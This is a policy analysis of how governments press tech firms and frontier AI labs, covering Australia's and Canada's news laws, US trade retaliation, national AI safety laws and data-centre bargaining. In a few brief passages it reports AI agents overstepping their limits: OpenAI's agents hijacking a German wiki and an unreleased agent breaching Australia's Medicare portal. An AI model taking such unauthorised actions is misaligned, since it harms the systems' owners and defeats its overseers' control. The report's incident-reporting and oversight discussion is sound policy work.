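A government that threatens employees may also get a less useful office, because a lab that fears arrests can keep its engineers and incident records elsewhere and send only salespeople, who know the least about safety. WILMAP's *New laws requiring social media platforms to hire local staff* (2021), a notice from a Stanford project that tracks internet liability laws, warned that local staff requirements can put individual representatives at risk. At an AI lab, they could include the engineer a safety institute most wants to call after an accident.

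The US government is at least as likely to retaliate over AI as over social media, because it treats the leading models as a matter of national security. A request for an incident report is much easier to defend than an order to silence a politician's supporters, though, and most host countries are close American allies. Even so, a regulator in Seoul or Canberra that fines a lab heavily may face pressure from the White House as well as a legal challenge from the lab.

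A host country can keep most of the practical benefit without endangering anyone. It can fine the company for its own decisions and hold a local employee responsible only for what that employee controls, such as passing a regulator's message to head office the same day and answering questions truthfully. Villa Nova could have met that standard in 2024 whatever Musk decided about the accounts.

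## Earlier cases where market access was the pressure point

Brazil got more from blocking X than from threatening its lawyer or seizing its money. But a company can also threaten to withdraw a service that people in the country use every day. Google and Meta already had offices in Australia and Canada when they both made this threat over laws that would make them pay for news, and Meta carried it out in both countries.

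### Why a company stays or leaves

Suppose a social network makes a $200 million annual profit in a country. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The government proposes a rule that would cost the network $30 million a year. Ten other governments are watching, and the network thinks that giving in would raise the chance of each one copying the rule by 40 percentage points. The expected cost of setting a precedent is therefore 10 × 0.4 × $30 million, or $120 million a year. Accepting the rule would cost $150 million a year and leaving would cost $200 million, so the network stays.

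More generally, a company leaves if C × (1 + np) is greater than R. C is the yearly cost of complying in one country, n is the number of other governments that might copy the rule, p is how much more likely each is to copy it if the company gives in, and R is what the company would lose each year by leaving. With ten such governments and a p of 0.4, each dollar spent on local compliance costs the company five dollars overall. The government can therefore impose at most $40 million a year in compliance costs before the network prefers to leave.

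| Invented case, in millions of dollars a year | Loss from withdrawing | Cost of complying locally | Cost of the precedent | Company's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild rule | 200 | 30 | 120 | Stay and comply |
| Strict rule | 200 | 50 | 200 | Leave |
| Mild rule in a smaller market | 100 | 30 | 120 | Leave |
| Mild rule for one feature that the company can drop | 20 | 30 | 120 | Drop the feature |

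A company can also leave briefly to see whether the government will back down. A week's absence would cost this network about $4 million. If that persuaded the government to make the rule $1 million a year cheaper, the network would save $5 million a year, because a milder rule also sets a cheaper precedent. The absence would also hurt the government by angering voters and leaving small firms unable to advertise. Neither side knows how much the other stands to lose, so both have reason to bluff.

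### Australia's bargaining code

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, which took effect in March 2021, lets the treasurer designate a platform. A designated platform must negotiate with news businesses over payment, and if they cannot agree, an arbitrator chooses between the two sides' final offers.

While parliament was considering the law, Google threatened to shut down its search engine in Australia, as Fortune (2021) reported. Microsoft publicly offered Bing as a replacement, which weakened Google's threat. Google stayed and began signing deals with publishers before the law passed.

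Facebook carried out its threat and blocked news in Australia from early on 18 February until 26 February, according to the research site snurb.info. Thomson Reuters' *Intellectual Property & Technology Law Noticeboard February 2021* (2021) noted that the block also hit government pages and emergency services. News made up only 4 percent of what people shared on Facebook, according to Swinburne University of Technology's *Facebook has pulled the trigger on news content* (2021). Facebook could therefore drop news and keep most of its Australian business, like the company in the last row of the table.

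The government offered amendments within a week. In the Australian Treasury's *Doorstop interview, Parliament House, Canberra* (2021), the treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, said a platform would get a month's notice before he designated it. According to InDaily's *Facebook to reinstate Aussie news after government amends code* (2021), platforms and publishers would also have more time to reach a deal before arbitration. The most valuable concession, described in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook refriends Australia after last-minute changes to media code*, would let Google and Facebook avoid the code altogether if they satisfied the government that they had struck enough deals outside it.

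The Australian Treasury's *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2022), a review of the code's first year, counted 23 agreements between publishers and Google and 13 with Meta, Facebook's parent company. Rod Sims, a former head of the competition regulator, estimated that the agreements had provided more than A$200 million. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation used its share to fill 57 regional posts. The Treasury concluded that publishers would probably not have got these agreements without the code, but neither the publishers nor the platforms let it see the contracts.

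Meta seems to have stopped negotiating in the second half of 2021. It turned away SBS, a public broadcaster, without giving a reason, and the government still did not designate Meta. In 2024, Meta refused to renew its three-year agreements. The communications minister, Michelle Rowland, said the government would "not be held ransom", Information Age reported. But if the government had designated Meta, the company could have blocked news again, leaving the arbitrator with no news to price.

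### The levy that replaced it

The government took more than two years to close this gap. On 20 August 2026, parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive, a levy that large platforms must pay whether or not they carry news, according to Stan's *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (2026). According to KPMG's *Australia* (2026), the rate is 2.75 percent of the service's advertising revenue in Australia. The levy applies to social networks with more than 5 million monthly users in Australia and search engines with more than 10 million, if the company earns more than A$250 million from that advertising.

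A platform can reduce the levy by making deals with at least eight news groups. Each dollar it spends cancels A$1.50 of the levy if the publisher is large and A$2 if it is small or medium-sized. A platform with A$1 billion in Australian advertising revenue would owe A$27.5 million, but could reduce that to zero by spending about A$18.3 million on deals with large publishers. No single group can account for more than a quarter of the levy, so a deal with the biggest publisher alone would not cancel it. UTS (2026) explains that if platforms pay the levy instead, a second new law distributes the money among news businesses.

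Blocking news no longer saves a platform any money. To escape the levy, Meta would have to shrink its Australian advertising or audience below the thresholds, which would cost it far more than 2.75 percent of its revenue. The Australian Government said the law closes a loophole in the old code. It is not yet clear whether the law will produce more deals, because the first financial year it covers is 2025–26 and companies have six months after the year ends to file a return.

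### Canada's news block and settlement

Canada passed its Online News Act, modelled on Australia's code, in June 2023. Meta began blocking news there on 1 August, more than four months before the law took effect. Later that month wildfires drove most of Yellowknife's 20,000 residents from their homes, and Canadian ministers urged Meta to let people share news about the fires. Meta refused, and the block was still in place two years later.

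Google had also said it would remove Canadian news from its search results, but in November 2023 it agreed instead to pay news businesses a total of C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. The government had estimated that its draft rules would cost Google C$172 million a year, so Google's threat probably made the payment much smaller.

The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research project at McGill University and the University of Toronto, studied the first year of Meta's block. Canadian news outlets lost about 85 percent of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. They did not make up the loss on other platforms, so their total social media engagement fell by 43 percent. Nearly a third of local outlets that had been active on social media stopped posting. Only about a fifth of Canadians knew that Meta was blocking news, and many still thought they were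 getting news from its platforms.

The block did the most damage to the publishers that parliament had wanted to help, and much less to Meta. Reuters reported in August 2023 that Facebook use in Canada had stayed roughly the same, though the report covered only the first few weeks after the block. Meta (2026) misstates this finding in its objections to the Australian levy, saying that the number of users rose and that Reuters confirmed it.

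Canada and Australia passed similar laws aimed at Google and Meta, and in both countries Google ended up paying while Meta blocked news. Google would be a worse product without news because people often use a search engine to find out what has just happened, whereas Facebook's users mostly came for other things.

### Pressure from Washington

A middle power that threatens an American company's access to its market may also have to deal with the US government. This happened to Canada over its digital services tax, which took 3 percent of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025 and covered revenue from 2022 onward. On 27 June, President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax and threatened new tariffs. Two days later, Canada announced that it would withdraw the tax.

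The talks resumed, but Canada gained little from the concession. On 1 August Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement from 25 to 35 percent. In October he ended the talks again, this time over a television advertisement.

Australia faced similar threats over its news levy. Deane, a law professor at Queensland University of Technology, noted reports that the government had paused the plan for fear of American tariffs. When the government published a draft in 2026, a White House spokesperson referred to "digital services taxes and other forms of foreign extortion" (quoted by Gray (2026), in *'Foreign Extortion', White House takes aim at News Bargaining Incentive*). Meta argued that the levy broke the two countries' free trade agreement. Constantin (2026) observed, in *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*, that Meta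 was also addressing this argument to American trade officials.

Australia answered that the levy applied to every platform above the thresholds, wherever it came from. That is true, although only foreign companies are large enough to owe it. CCIA's *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), a briefing by an American technology lobby group, makes a narrower objection that is harder to answer. It points out that a platform can reduce the levy only by spending money with Australian news businesses, and argues that the trade agreement forbids such conditions.

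The Australian parliament passed the levy anyway, and raised the rate from 2.5 to 2.75 percent on the last day. The United States had put a 12.5 percent tariff on Australian exports in July, but it did the same to many other countries, citing weak bans on forced labour, according to Capital Brief's *Trump hits Australia with 12.5% tariff*. CCIA has since called on American officials to prepare a trade response to the levy.

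Australia could take this risk more easily than Canada, because Canada sells about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States and Australia sells less than a tenth. By this measure, Japan and South Korea, which sell large numbers of cars to the United States, are also more exposed than Australia.

An AI safety law would probably draw the same complaint of discrimination, because a rule for the most capable models would fall mostly on American companies. But the law would not take a share of their revenue or require them to buy local products, so a government could defend it to Washington more easily than Canada could defend its tax.

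### The limits of a national order

In April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed service at a Sydney church. Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered X to remove 65 posts showing the attack. X hid the posts from users in Australia but left them up for everyone else. The commissioner asked the Federal Court for a worldwide order, because Australians could still see the posts by using a virtual private network to appear to be abroad.

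The court granted a temporary order, but in May Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend it. Australian law required X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the posts. Kennett thought parliament was unlikely to have intended this to include removing them worldwide, because an Australian official would then be deciding what people in every other country could see. He also thought an American court would probably not enforce such an order. The commissioner dropped the case in June, so no court gave a final ruling on the point.

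Australia did get the posts removed for most people in Australia, which was what it could most easily enforce. A lab could respond to a national order about an unsafe model in the same way, by blocking the model or adding a filter in that country alone. This would protect local users from some harms but do little against a hacker abroad who used the same model to attack an Australian hospital. Parliament could write a law that clearly applied to conduct overseas, but Australia would still need a way to make the company obey it.

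### What the offices changed

The local offices provided spokespeople for Google and Meta. William Easton, who ran Facebook's office for Australia and New Zealand, defended the 2021 block and then announced its end in *Changes to Sharing and Viewing News on Facebook in Australia* (Easton, 2021). But Frydenberg also negotiated directly with Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who could decide to restore the news. There is no public sign that Easton's office could have prevented the block.

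Having a local office did not settle whether the parent company was subject to local law. According to a photo caption in The New Daily (2021), Facebook said that it had no commercial presence in Australia and no contracts with users there. It had made a similar argument when the Australian privacy regulator sued its American parent over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In 2022 an appeal court allowed that case to go ahead because the parent appeared to be doing business in Australia by placing and reading small files on Australians' devices, which it could have done without an office there.

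The new levy similarly covers advertising aimed at Australians even if both the advertiser and the company selling the space are abroad, according to KPMG. A local office may still help the government collect the money, since every company in the group, including an Australian subsidiary, is liable for the whole amount.

The offices also did not discourage Meta from withdrawing. It blocked news in both countries without having to close an office or stop selling advertisements, so its staff and premises were never at risk. Google had offices too, so a local presence cannot explain why one company paid and the other did not.

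### Whether an AI lab would leave more readily

Leaving a country would probably hurt an AI lab more than a social network with the same revenue there. People return to a social network after a block because their friends are still on it, but a bank that loses access to Claude has to move its work to another model and may not move back. Customers in other countries might also decide that a lab that had left one market was a risky supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic both want companies to build their models into everyday work, so their doubts could cost the labs more than the lost local sales.

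On the other hand, leaving a market frees up the expensive processors a lab uses to run large models. A lab that is short of processors can use them to serve customers elsewhere, so it would lose less than its local revenue suggests. A social network saves much less by turning users away.

A lab can also withhold a single model or feature, as Meta did with news. The lab gives up much less this way than by leaving, because customers can keep using older models while it argues with the government. Withholding a model can still hurt the host country, as the loss of Anthropic's newest models did in June 2026, though Washington imposed that loss.

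OpenAI's early record in Europe suggests that labs would rather stay in a large market. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI, which had no office in Italy at the time, blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding age checks and giving people in Europe a way to object to the use of their data for training. In May 2023 Sam Altman said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI law, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

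Italy asked for changes that OpenAI could make within a month, so the company had little reason to stay out of the Italian market. A lab could also easily accept a safety institute's request to test a model for two weeks if the institute could work while the lab finished its own checks. If the lab had to delay its worldwide launch for the tests, it would lose two weeks of sales everywhere for the sake of one country. It would probably launch on time elsewhere and late in that country, so the institute would be testing a model that the rest of the world was already using.

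Australia's levy does not apply to the chatbots that labs sell. It covers search engines that use AI to summarise their results, but not stand-alone models that answer without searching the internet. Its design could still be useful for AI safety. If a duty to report incidents applied to every company with enough Australian customers, a lab could not avoid reporting by withholding one model. It would have to give up its whole Australian business, which few labs would think worthwhile.

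## Laws that require reporting, testing or a local representative

Australia's news levy applies to any platform that sells enough advertising aimed at Australians, wherever its staff are based. Lawmakers can likewise impose safety duties on an AI lab whether or not it has a local office. By December 2026 the European Union and South Korea had such laws in force, and Australia had announced one. Japan, Singapore and Canada still relied mostly on cooperation.

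### How a law reaches a company with no office

A legislature can impose a duty based on something that happens inside the country, such as a sale or the collection of a resident's data. The EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, including companies based elsewhere. South Korea's AI Basic Act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Singapore's data protection law expressly covers organisations with no office there.

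Canadian judges look for a "real and substantial connection" to Canada. In *Lawson v. Accusearch* (2007), a Wyoming company had sold background reports on Canadians. The privacy commissioner thought she had no jurisdiction to investigate, but the Federal Court ruled that she did.

Regulators find it harder to enforce a law against a foreign company than to establish jurisdiction over it, because a company with no local office often has no staff or money within the regulator's reach. The regulator can still fine the company, but American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments.

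European regulators have struggled to make Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, comply with their decisions. France's privacy regulator fined it €20 million in 2022 for collecting people's photographs without a legal basis, and another €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying with the first decision. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. It said that earlier fines had not changed Clearview's conduct and that it would look into holding the directors personally liable.

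Clearview had little European business to lose, but OpenAI and Anthropic have many paying customers in the countries that might regulate them, and a regulator can put pressure on a lab through those customers. The Dutch regulator warned organisations in the Netherlands that using Clearview was illegal. A similar warning about ChatGPT or Claude could cost a lab far more than an unpaid fine, but it would also disrupt the banks and ministries that use the product, so a government would probably issue one only after a serious breach.

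A local representative rule gives the regulator a contact in the country who is legally required to pass its messages on to the company, but it does not put the company's money or records within the regulator's reach.

### The European Union

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

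The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold. It must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives signatories two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

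A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it puts a model on the market. The representative checks that the technical documents exist, keeps copies for ten years and hands them over on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. The Act's fines for general-purpose models apply to the provider, so a representative is much less exposed than X's lawyer was in Brazil.

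The Commission's enforcement powers took effect only on 2 August 2026. The Commission acts mainly through the AI Office, which can start by demanding documents. If the documents do not show whether the provider is complying, or if the office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can request access through the model's API or other technical means, including the source code.

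The Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A provider that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

The best-known case of the AI Office struggling to get access to a model is the EU's weeks of negotiation over Anthropic's Mythos. The negotiation came before the enforcement powers began, when officials could not yet threaten a fine, so it is poor evidence about how well those powers work.

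Even with its new powers, the AI Office has no general right to test models before release. Under the code, a lab normally sends the office a report on a model's risks around the time it puts the model on the European market, and the office may not evaluate the model until much later. If a lab offers a model only to organisations in the United States, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 in September, the office probably has weak grounds for demanding access at all.

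The reporting duty also has a gap, because the Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. If an agent breaks into a website and hurts nobody, the incident may not count, though it could be an early sign of something worse. The Act also requires reports to authorities, not to the public, so Europeans may learn of an incident from the press, as they did when OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki.

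### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply only to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The developer must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. The Act gives the country's AI Safety Institute no right to test a model before release. The threshold may exclude some dangerous systems, because labs keep finding ways to build better models with the same amount of computation.

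The representative rule uses different thresholds, based on revenue and daily users, and applies only to foreign companies with no office in Korea. The representative sends the safety results to the ministry and helps the company meet its duties for "high-impact" uses of AI, such as healthcare or hiring. If the representative breaks these rules, the company is responsible under the Act.

The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so a lab would risk none before January 2027. Even after that, the maximum fine is about $20,000, less than a frontier lab spends on one engineer's salary and computing in a few days. A lab would therefore have little reason to obey an order unless it cared about its reputation in Korea or its relations with the ministry.

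A lab that opens an office in Seoul no longer needs a representative. The office provides an address for official letters, but the Act does not require anyone there to know about safety. A lab could replace a law firm that had a duty to deliver safety results with a sales team that has no such duty, although the lab itself would still have to deliver them. South Korea has already closed a similar gap in its privacy law. Since October 2025, a foreign company that needs a privacy representative and has a Korean subsidiary must appoint the subsidiary rather than an outside firm.

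### Japan, Singapore and Canada

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force in September 2025, directs companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give the companies guidance and advice. The Act imposes no fines and does not require a lab to submit a model for testing. Japan can still regulate labs through other laws. For example, the Companies Act requires a foreign company that does continuous business in Japan to register and to have at least one representative who lives there.

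Singapore has no general law on frontier AI. It publishes detailed governance frameworks, including one for AI agents, and offers testing tools, but companies can choose whether to use them. In October, K. Shanmugam called on labs to report AI-related cyber incidents promptly, but Singapore had not made this a general duty.

Canada came closer to a binding law with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which its government introduced in 2022. The bill included fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue for the worst offences, but it died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. A voluntary code from 2023 calls for developers of advanced generative AI to assess risks and test their systems. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI made promises to Canada about reporting to the police. No law required these promises, and how OpenAI keeps them is largely up to the company.

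All three countries require companies to report certain leaks of personal data. In Singapore, a company must notify the regulator within three days of deciding that a breach is serious enough to report. These laws apply to AI labs like other businesses. They would apply if an agent copied patients' records, but not normally if an agent stole statistics or a model helped someone design a weapon.

### What Australia has proposed

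Australia has no frontier AI safety law in force. The parliamentary committee that questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October had until 30 November 2026 to report on AI, including whether existing laws were adequate, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). In July, ministers Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised national AI standards in *AI in Australia's interests*. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft them, and the government expected to introduce a bill in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The main subjects at that stage were data centres' energy use and payment for Australian writers and artists.

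PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper from the prime minister's department, sought views on requirements for large data centres and on conditions for companies that train models in Australia. In September, the consultation also covered the safety of frontier models, as International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) notes. The journalist cmwlsn welcomed this in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (2026) on 18 September, a day before news of the Medicare breach reached the prime minister's office. The breach therefore added urgency to an idea that officials already had.

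The government ordered a rapid review the following week. According to PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the reviewers would consider what AI companies should have to report, how agencies should pass on warnings, and whether existing offences and penalties were enough to deter such incidents. The department worked with the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, which had taken days to pass on OpenAI's warning.

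On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but it did not publish the findings behind them. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the recommendations address everything the reviewers found, including any faults in the government's own response.

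Accepting the recommendations commits the government to less than it may seem. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes three of them:

- Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents.
- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for companies that come forward.
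- Recommendation 8 is to consider criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of regulation, and an offence for a developer that "fails to take reasonable steps" to prevent harm by its model.

None of this creates a legal duty yet, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out.

Recommendation 3 would usefully go further than the EU's rule, because a lab might have to report that a model had misbehaved even when nobody was hurt. Recommendation 4 builds on an existing Australian protection that limits how agencies can use what a company tells them about a cyberattack. Extending it to AI would give a lab less reason to delay a warning while it consults its lawyers. But if the protection were too broad, a careless company could avoid punishment by reporting its own failures.

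### The planned regulator

Albanese announced a firmer plan on the same day, and EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) distinguishes it from the review's recommendations. Frontier AI companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks from their models, and quickly notify the government of incidents. They would also have to allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks, and adapt as the government updates its standards.

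A new regulator would enforce these duties. *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (Xinhua, 2026) makes clear that the regulator still needs legislation, although *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) describes it as already established. The government has not said how large the penalties would be, how quickly a lab would have to report, or whether evaluators would see a model before its release. These details will determine whether Australia gets something like Britain's early access or only a right to inspect models already in public use.

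The plan would apply to all frontier companies that want to operate in Australia, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026). A lab could avoid the law by closing its Sydney office and selling to Australians over the internet if "operate" means having staff or premises in the country, but not if it means having Australian customers. The bill should also explicitly cover models in training abroad. OpenAI's agent reached the Medicare portal before the company had released the model, and Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the new rules would have covered the incident.

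Criminal law is the least settled area. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over Medicare. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argued that the people who run AI companies should be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to matter. The proposed "failure to prevent" offence would apply to the company rather than to those people. That would be safer for a manager in Sydney, who might otherwise be the only person the police could reach, but it would also worry an executive in San Francisco less.

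According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations and the regulator would check compliance. The Australian Computer Society asked where the staff for this work would come from. The institute's A$7.5 million budget makes this a serious problem, because a legal right to test a model is of little use if the testers cannot find its flaws.

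### Access, speed and durability

The table separates laws in force from proposals. It leaves out general privacy and company law.

| Jurisdiction | Status in December 2026 | Incident reporting | Government testing | Representative | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | In force; enforcement powers since August 2026 | Serious incidents | AI Office can evaluate models | Required of providers based outside the EU | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
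| South Korea | In force; no fines before January 2027 | Results of the developer's own safety work | Voluntary | Required of large foreign companies with no Korean office | 30 million won |
| Japan | In force | Voluntary | Voluntary | None | None |
| Singapore | No frontier AI law | Voluntary | Voluntary | None | None |
| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | Voluntary | Voluntary | None | None |
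| Australia | Proposed; bill expected in early 2027 | Rapid notice to the government | Independent evaluation | Not announced | "Significant", with no amount given |

No government has yet obtained as much access by legal order as the labs have voluntarily given UK AISI. This is partly because testers need help from a lab's engineers, who can comply with an order without being helpful. But Britain also had more time and money than the EU, whose powers are only four months old. A fairer comparison will be possible once the EU's AI Office has used those powers against a lab that refused to cooperate.

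A government can also start voluntary cooperation, as Australia did with Anthropic, sooner than it can enforce a new law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. South Korea's parliament passed its law in December 2024, and the first fine is still at least a month away.

Once a law is in force, however, a deadline can produce information faster than voluntary disclosure does. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia what it had found. A law with a five-day limit, like the one in the EU's code, would have brought the warning more than three weeks sooner if it had covered that kind of incident and OpenAI had obeyed it.

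Legal requirements are harder to withdraw than voluntary arrangements, because a lab can end a voluntary arrangement on its own, while a government normally needs its parliament's approval to repeal a statute. Governments can still weaken laws before they take full effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, though not its duties for general-purpose models.

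A testing law would not have protected Britain's early access in September either. A law covering services offered in Britain would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering the model only to American organisations. If the American government had allowed sales to Britain but forbidden early tests, a strict law would have forced Anthropic to keep the model off the British market. That would have protected Britain from an untested model, but its hospitals and banks would have lost a model they might have used to find flaws in their software.

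### The labs' objections

Labs object that every new testing law makes them repeat work. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a US federal agency such as CAISI. The request was self-interested but has some merit. If ten governments each ran the same test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons, the lab's engineers would have to support ten teams, and the governments would learn little more than they would from one test.

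Governments can address this without giving up their powers. Australia could accept a British test report for the risks both countries share and use its own small institute to test for risks the British had missed, such as attacks on Australian government systems. It would need the right to see the full report, and to run its own test if the British one came late or not at all. Otherwise, Australia would lose its check on the shared risks whenever the US government persuaded a lab to exclude British testers.

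The objection applies much less to a duty to report. A lab has to investigate a serious incident anyway, and sending a short notice to another government takes little extra work. Publishing a safety framework should also be easy for a company that already writes one for California and the EU.

Security is a better reason for caution, because a tester could leak a version of a model without safeguards, which would be valuable to criminals and foreign spies. Testers can reduce the risk by working on the lab's own servers, so that they never hold a copy, or in a secure government building. Incident reports can leave out details that would let someone repeat an attack. These precautions deal with most of the danger from reporting, but a young institute with poor security should not receive an unprotected model just because the law entitles it to one.

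The argument that goodwill can disappear is strongest for incident reporting, because a lab has the most reason to stay silent about its own embarrassing mistakes. Goodwill still matters for testing before release, even when a government has legal powers, because a lab's engineers know where the weaknesses are likely to be. A host country would therefore do well to require incident reports first, and to keep cooperating with the labs on technical work while it builds an institute with the skills to use a legal right to test.

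The labs have made the first step politically easier. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed mandatory reporting before the Australian parliament, and OpenAI has since offered to work with the government on the bill, according to So. Its help could make the rules more practical, but would also give it a say in how the law defines an incident, and a narrow definition would let it file far fewer reports.

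## Other sources of leverage: data centres, testing skill and joint action

A government without a strong law can try to bargain with something the labs want, such as land and electricity for data centres, or testers who find flaws that the labs' own staff missed. Several governments can also make the same demand together, so a lab has more to lose by refusing.

### The obsolescing bargain

The Harvard economist Raymond Vernon explained in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) why a host country's bargaining power often grows after a foreign company invests. He was thinking mainly of mines and oilfields. Before a company digs a copper mine, nobody knows how much the mine will earn, and the company can still go elsewhere, so the government offers low taxes and few conditions. Once the mine is making money, the government can raise taxes, demand a share or seize the mine, because the company cannot move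 it. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" because the project's success makes the original terms out of date. Chile nationalised its large American-owned copper mines in 1971.

The host's extra power comes from the money that the company cannot get back. Suppose a data centre will earn $20 billion over the life of its servers, after running costs. The company must spend $5 billion on the building and its power supply and $10 billion on the servers. (These numbers are invented, though the split is close to Epoch AI's estimate.) Before construction, the company will accept any conditions that cost it less than $5 billion. Just after the site opens, it could sell the servers for perhaps $8 billion but might get little for the building, so it will stay unless new conditions cost more than $12 billion. When the servers wear out and the company must spend another $10 billion to replace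 them, the limit falls to $10 billion, still twice the original limit.

A leased office gives a government very little of this leverage, because a lab that abandons one loses only a tiny fraction of what a data centre costs.

Vernon's pattern is weaker for companies whose technology keeps changing. Stephen Kobrin, who studied foreign manufacturers in developing countries, found in 1987 that their bargaining position did not steadily weaken as mining companies' did. A manufacturer could keep offering new technology that the host country could not easily get elsewhere. A frontier lab is in a similar position, because a government that imposed tougher terms on the lab's data centre this year would still want the lab's next model.

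### The lesson from Australian gas

Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science and technology, sees the country's gas boom as a warning. "We let the boom set the terms," he has said, according to *Australia's AI Strategy Is Australia*, an essay by the head of a university library. Households and factories ended up paying more for their own country's gas, and the government reserved some of it for Australians only a decade after the damage. The essay concludes that bargaining power over data centres "peaks before approval and decays afterwards".

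By Vernon's reasoning, Australia should have been strongest after the gas companies had built their plants. But exporters had signed long contracts with foreign buyers, and a government that interferes with such contracts discourages future investment. Australia promotes itself to data centre companies as a stable place with reliable courts, so it can rarely change the terms for an existing site without damaging that reputation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted this limit in July 2026, the day after he promised mandatory standards for data centres. When a reporter asked whether the standards would cover sites already under construction, he said "You can't retrofit" and that they would therefore apply to new proposals.

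Vernon describes what a government could take from a company that cannot leave, but the gas case is a better guide to what Australia is likely to take. Australia's best chance to ask for anything, including safety commitments, is therefore before it approves a site. It still has time to ask, because eleven large data centre projects, with a combined maximum demand of 5.4 gigawatts, were in the queue for a grid connection at the end of March.

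### What Australia asks of data centres

The government published its expectations of data centre developers on 23 March 2026. They cover the national interest, energy, water, the workforce and innovation, according to w.media's *Australian government sets national expectations for data centres* (2026). A developer that ignores them risks a slower approval. They are not legally binding, but they will influence which projects federal regulators deal with first, as the law firm HWL Ebsworth's *Australia’s new AI data centre expectations come with a green price tag* explains.

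In July, Albanese and colleagues promised to turn some of these expectations into law. Large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supplies, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut their power use when the grid needs it, and use water efficiently. The federal government would work with the states on where to put them. Albanese also wanted national rules to stop the states bidding against each other for projects.

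Other expectations are still only requests. The government asks companies that provide large amounts of computing power to offer some to Australian start-ups, researchers and charities "on favourable terms". It also asks major investors to employ engineers and researchers in Australia and buy from local suppliers. The industry's main lobby group has already questioned what role the government should have in these commercial arrangements.

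Anthropic was reportedly looking for A$21.6 billion worth of data centre capacity in Australia. In July, a television interviewer asked Albanese whether he would let the company walk away rather than weaken copyright protection for Australian writers and artists. He replied that Australia's advantages would keep the investment coming. If Anthropic had not yet signed a contract, the government had the most bargaining power at this point, but the argument was about copyright rather than AI safety.

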